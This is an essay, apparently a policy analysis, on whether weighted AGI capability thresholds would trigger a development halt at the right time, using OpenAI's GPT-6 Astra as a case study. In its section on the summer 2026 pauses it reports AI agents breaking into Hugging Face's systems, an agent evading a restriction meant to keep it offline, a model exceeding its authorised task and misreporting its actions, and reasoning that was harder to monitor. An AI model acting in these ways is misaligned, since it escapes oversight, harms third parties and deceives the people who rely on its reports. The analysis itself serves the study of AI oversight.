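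Pay is a weaker guide to political influence. Soldiers and police officers earn a small share of all wages, but a ruler who can replace them with machines no longer needs their cooperation. A threshold for this danger could weight most work by wages and add a separate limit for the few occupations that political power directly depends on.

A halt on training would also reduce this danger less than the others. A system that can do half of all paid work can keep displacing people for years after developers stop building stronger systems, as more employers adopt it. So the threshold would have to be well below the share of work at which people lose their influence, or governments would need to limit how employers use existing systems.

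## GPT-6 Astra judged under each weighting

OpenAI rated its model GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity on 1 September 2026 and began releasing it two days later. Within a week, two of the most prominent people in the industry had said that AGI had arrived. This makes Astra a useful test case, since officials should be able to use each weighting to decide whether a halt was due.

### The claims that AGI had arrived

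At the launch Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there," according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026). Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he left users to decide whether Astra meets the definition. The following Monday Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on social media that "AGI has arrived". The magazine Information Age notes that Nvidia is a major partner of OpenAI. The AI researcher Toby Walsh was sceptical when he spoke to the magazine.

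Brockman's claim had no obvious practical effect, because the AGI clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft appears to have lapsed in April.

Neither man named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The society, a research association, assessed Astra against tests researchers have proposed, from Alan Turing's imitation game onward. In that game, a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, and the society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models.

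The society also keeps Astra's results separate from those of a stronger, unreleased OpenAI model, which produced a proposed proof for a famous problem about fluid flow. Astra's part was to formalise and check the proof. This separation makes sense for judging whether one system is general, but it may be too lenient for judging danger, because a company can run both models together.

One test on the society's list has the form of a weighted threshold. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, and the policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks and said that success at eight or more would be strong evidence of generality. Each task has a weight of 10%, and q is 80%. Marcus cited these tasks in his reply to Huang, who had given neither a list of domains nor a required share.

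### What each weighting could establish

| Rule | What officials would need to know | Published evidence on Astra | Verdict in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten domains with equal weights | Scores against a well-educated adult | There seems to be no ten-domain score; other tests cover parts of several domains | Unknown |
| Most economically valuable work | Share of paid work in which Astra outperforms people | OpenAI released no GDPval result at launch; an outside version ranks Astra only against other models | Unknown |
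| Better than all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks | Results against the best people | Astra falls short of skilled people on at least two tests | Probably not met |
| Any-one rule with the limit at Critical | OpenAI's rating in each category | Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, below High in AI self-improvement | Met |

The ten-domain score is the hardest to reconstruct. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives dozens of results but mostly compares Astra with other models. Astra scores 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, whose research-level problems are much harder than the calculus in the AGI Score, so it seems very likely to earn full marks in mathematics. The post's tables contain no test of hearing or of whether Astra would remember next week what a user taught it today. A new feature lets Astra keep notes during long coding sessions and search what it did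 earlier, but Hendrycks and colleagues would probably class that as a workaround for missing memory. Any figures for hearing and long-term memory storage, which make up 20% of the total, would be guesses.

Even in a domain with good data, whether Astra passes can depend on the software used to test it. In ARC-AGI-3, a system has to work out the goals and rules of unfamiliar environments by exploring them. Astra scored 62.7% with the neutral software that the test's organiser, ARC Prize, uses for all models, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next. If the pass mark is 80%, Astra passes only with the adapter, but it passes with either software if the mark is the average human tester's score, which TechRepublic puts at 48%.

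*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, adds that once a leading model figures out how an environment works, it generally needs about as many actions as a person. But ARC Prize warns that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

The economic evidence has a more surprising gap, because OpenAI left its own GDPval test out of Astra's launch materials. The nearest substitute is an adaptation of GDPval run by Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models. On that test, Astra rated about 45 Elo points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Elo ratings summarise head-to-head comparisons, and on the usual scale a 45-point deficit means that judges would prefer Astra's work to Sol's about 44% of the time. A wage-weighted threshold depends on how often Astra matches a human expert, which a comparison with Sol doesn't measure.

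Astra did better on other tests of office work. It gained about 90 Elo points on Artificial Analysis's test of projects that last several weeks. In OpenAI's results, it scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, compared with Sol's 18.1%. On the GDPval tasks, Astra averaged only 24 turns to Sol's 45, so it may have stopped too soon. Training priorities could also matter. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) reports that an experimental GPT-5 did better on GDPval after further training for that purpose.

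Artificial Analysis also averages many tests into a single Intelligence Index, and Astra's standing on it depends heavily on which tests are included. In the version that OpenAI quoted at launch, Astra scored 61.2, barely ahead of Sol at 60.9 and behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.7. Six days later, on a newer version, Artificial Analysis put Astra at 53, level with Fable 5.1 and 6 points ahead of Sol.

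Ruling out a threshold near 100% is easier than confirming a threshold of one half, because a few failures are enough. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports two likely examples of such failures. Astra solved about 78% of 41 real problems from OpenAI's research experiments, all of which experienced researchers had already solved. It scored 45% on a test of correcting faulty laboratory procedures, even when testers counted every refusal as a success, while a scientist at the 80th percentile scored 54%. On these two tasks, Astra does not appear close to the standard in the Statement on Superintelligence.

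The any-one rule is the only one under which Astra definitely meets the threshold. OpenAI concluded from its own tests and expert assessments that Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity. The outside evidence is somewhat weaker. Irregular, a security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34, but it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's own experts reported success against hardened software. OpenAI's rating is more credible than a company's claim that its model is safe, because it obliged OpenAI to add expensive safeguards and delay its own product.

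OpenAI has treated models as High in cybersecurity since February 2026, so a halt set at High would have begun about seven months before one set at Critical.

### What stopped work in August and September

OpenAI did interrupt its work several times that summer, for reasons that only partly match any weighting.

| When (2026) | What OpenAI stopped | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| After an incident in July, for two weeks | Certain frontier training, including some for Astra | Security requirement, prompted by the conduct of other models |
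| From 7 August | Work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter controls | Security requirement, prompted by a capability finding |
| Until 28 August | A large training run for future versions of Astra | Security requirement |
| After an incident on 20 September | Training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models | Conduct, and the gap in security it exposed |
| Reported on 28 September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Conduct |

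The July incident began when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. Fortune (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol took part, along with an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated; Astra was not involved. Sol was rated only High, so an any-one rule with its limit at Critical would not have stopped it beforehand. The harm resulted from a model's conduct and occurred before any model's ability had reached Critical.

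On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra's abilities had reached the Critical level. It paused only the activities that fell short of its new controls, and each could resume once it met them. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that this may be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and judged that the safeguards were now good enough for release.

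In September, an agent's behaviour triggered a pause at OpenAI. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, an agent in training got around a restriction meant to keep it offline. Monitors raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI ended the run about two and a half hours later. It then stopped training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models until it had taken further precautions. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* describes a narrower pause, limited to training on tasks with external tools, in which case other training may have continued.

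OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a different model from the one in the September incident, because it sometimes exceeded its authorised task and did not always report accurately what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). One improvement was that it was less inclined to give up when a task became hard, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. Persistence would raise a model's score in almost any weighted sum of abilities, but the sum would not include the faults that kept GPT-6.1 from release.

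Conduct is also hard to measure. In an OpenAI test modelled on the July incident, the earlier GPT-6 Astra never went beyond its authorised target, while Sol, tested without its production safeguards, went beyond it 48% of the time. But Mint reported that the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulation. On 9 September OpenAI added a warning to the system card that observing no failures does not show that a model is reliable in other settings.

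OpenAI also found that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's. It still released the model, although Pachocki said the company would not scale further if monitoring deteriorated beyond a certain level. OpenAI's November proposals would make this a formal condition for passing a capability threshold.

The September pause was still in force at the end of the month, when the press reported that GPT-6.1 had been cancelled. OpenAI had made lifting the pause conditional on new safeguards and had not set a date. GPT-6 Astra stayed on the market after both decisions. On 29 September, OpenAI added a section to Astra's system card about "dots", a new line of always-on agents that run on the model.

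### When a weighted sum tracks danger

Astra's record doesn't show whether better weights could have made a general score sensitive to danger, but we can calculate how large the weights would have to be.

Suppose testers score every domain pass or fail. Let C be the dangerous domains, w(C) their total weight and q the share required for a halt. A halt that tracks danger should begin when a system masters C and should leave other systems alone. Two extreme systems set the conditions:

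- A system that masters only C scores w(C). It triggers the halt only if w(C) ≥ q.
- A system that masters everything except C scores 1 − w(C). It stays below the threshold only if w(C) > 1 − q.

The dangerous domains must carry at least half of the weight, whatever the value of q. If q is just above one half, they must carry most of the weight, and if q is 90%, they must carry at least 90%. Lowering q below one half doesn't help, because the second condition then becomes the stricter one. At q = 30%, for example, w(C) has to exceed 70%.

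Wage weights fall far short of this. Information security analysts and computer research scientists each earn at most 3.6% of the pay in GDPval's 44 occupations, or about 7% together, if both count as computer-based work. Equal weights also fall short unless most of the listed domains are dangerous.

| Weighting | w(C) | Score of a system that masters only C | Score of a system that masters everything else |
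|---|---|---|---|
| Wage shares, two dangerous occupations | At most 7% | At most 7% | At least 93% |
| Ten equal domains, one dangerous | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| Ten equal domains, two dangerous | 20% | 20% | 80% |
| Ten equal domains, six dangerous | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| Risk weights from the four-domain example | 90% | 90% | 10% |

With q at 51%, the first three weightings let the dangerous system continue and halt the harmless one. The AGI Score does worse than its row of ten equal domains implies, because it doesn't directly test cyberattack or pathogen design, so w(C) is zero.

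Developers try to build something like the second system by training models to refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI left Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 out of some of its biology comparisons because those models refuse most of the questions. A model that refuses may still have dangerous abilities that someone could unlock. But if a developer built a model that was excellent at ordinary work and had never learned the dangerous abilities, a wage-weighted threshold would still stop it.

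So far the test has been whether a system masters all of C. But if any one dangerous domain is enough for a disaster, each has to trigger the halt alone, so each needs a weight of at least q. At q = 51%, two such domains would need 102% of the total weight, which is impossible. The risk weights in the table give cyberattack and pathogen design 45% each, so a system that has mastered only pathogen design scores 45% and doesn't trigger the halt.

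If OpenAI's three tracked categories had equal weights and a Critical rating counted as a pass, Astra would score 33%. It would miss a threshold that required a pass in most categories, even though it can attack well-defended systems without human guidance.

Drafters could lower q until any one dangerous domain is enough to reach it. With two dangerous domains, q can be at most 50%, and with ten, at most 10%. The harmless domains together must also weigh less than q, so that they cannot reach it on their own. This rule no longer measures whether a system is good at most things. It has the same effect as requiring any one of the dangerous capabilities, so drafters may as well write that instead.

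For some dangers no weights work at all, whatever the value of q. Suppose one danger requires skills a and b together, and another requires c and d. The letters also stand for the weights. Both complete pairs should trigger the halt, so

a + b ≥ q and c + d ≥ q, which makes the total of all four at least 2q.

A system with a and c has half the skills for each danger and can carry out neither, and the same is true of a system with b and d. Neither should trigger the halt, so

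a + c < q and b + d < q, which makes the same total less than 2q.

The two requirements contradict each other. The earlier rule for loss of control, which takes the lowest score within each danger and then the highest of those scores, avoids this contradiction.

### Whether dangerous abilities arrive with the rest

Defenders of general thresholds can reply that these are worst cases, because AI abilities tend to rise together. If systems always become broadly competent before they become dangerous, a general score will identify them under any weighting.

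How broad it has to be follows from the same formula. Let r be the share of ordinary work, by weight, that a system has mastered by the time it masters C. It triggers the halt if

w(C) + (1 − w(C)) × r ≥ q, or r ≥ (q − w(C)) / (1 − w(C)).

If dangerous occupations carry 7% of the wage weight and the threshold q is 51%, an AI that has mastered those occupations meets the threshold only if r, the share of other work it has mastered, is at least 47%. With ten equally weighted domains, two of them dangerous, r must be at least 39%. If q is 90%, the minimum rises to 89% under wage weights and 88% under equal weights. A wage-weighted threshold of "most" work therefore serves as a warning only if AI masters nearly half of ordinary paid work before it masters the dangerous work.

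Astra partly supports the reply. The first model that OpenAI rated Critical was among the best available at mathematics, programming and computer use, not just a specialist in hacking. Astra improved on Sol in every ability that OpenAI's launch tables measure for both models. However, OpenAI chose which tests to put in the launch post, and it did not include GDPval, on which Astra scored lower than Sol.

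The improvements were very uneven. A model close to 100% has little room to gain, so it is fairer to compare how much of the remaining gap Astra closed.

| Test | Field | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Share of the gap to 100% closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research mathematics | 83.0% | 97.6% | 86% |
| SRE-Bench | Cybersecurity | 55.9% | 88.0% | 73% |
| Terminal-Bench Science | Scientific computing | 22.4% | 64.6% | 54% |
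| AutomationBench | Business workflows | 18.1% | 41.4% | 28% |
| DeepSWE | Software engineering | 72.7% | 74.1% | 5% |
| Internal Design Tasks | Design | 47.4% | 50.0% | 5% |
| MedChemBench | Medicinal chemistry | 47.4% | 49.3% | 4% |
| LifeSciBench | Life sciences | 59.9% | 60.3% | 1% |

Astra made one of its largest gains in cybersecurity and one of its smallest in the life sciences, although both domains involve serious dangers. Refusals may have lowered the biology results, since Astra declines biology questions more often than earlier models did. But SecureBio, a non-profit that tested Astra for biological risks, still found mixed results after excluding refusals. Astra set a record on one virology test, matched Sol on another measure and scored 6 points lower on a third.

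OpenAI's ratings show the same unevenness between dangers, with Astra at Critical in cybersecurity but still below High in AI self-improvement. Even a threshold that tracked one danger well would therefore have given little information about the others. This fits the earlier evidence that abilities are less correlated among the newest models than in samples that mix strong and weak ones.

The published results don't settle the value of r. Astra may have mastered more than 47% of ordinary paid work before it reached Critical, so that it met a wage-weighted threshold in time, or it may have mastered much less. GDPval would have been the natural benchmark to check, at least for work on a computer. But on the only version with a result for Astra, the model scored slightly lower than its predecessor, while OpenAI's cybersecurity rating rose from High to Critical with the same release.
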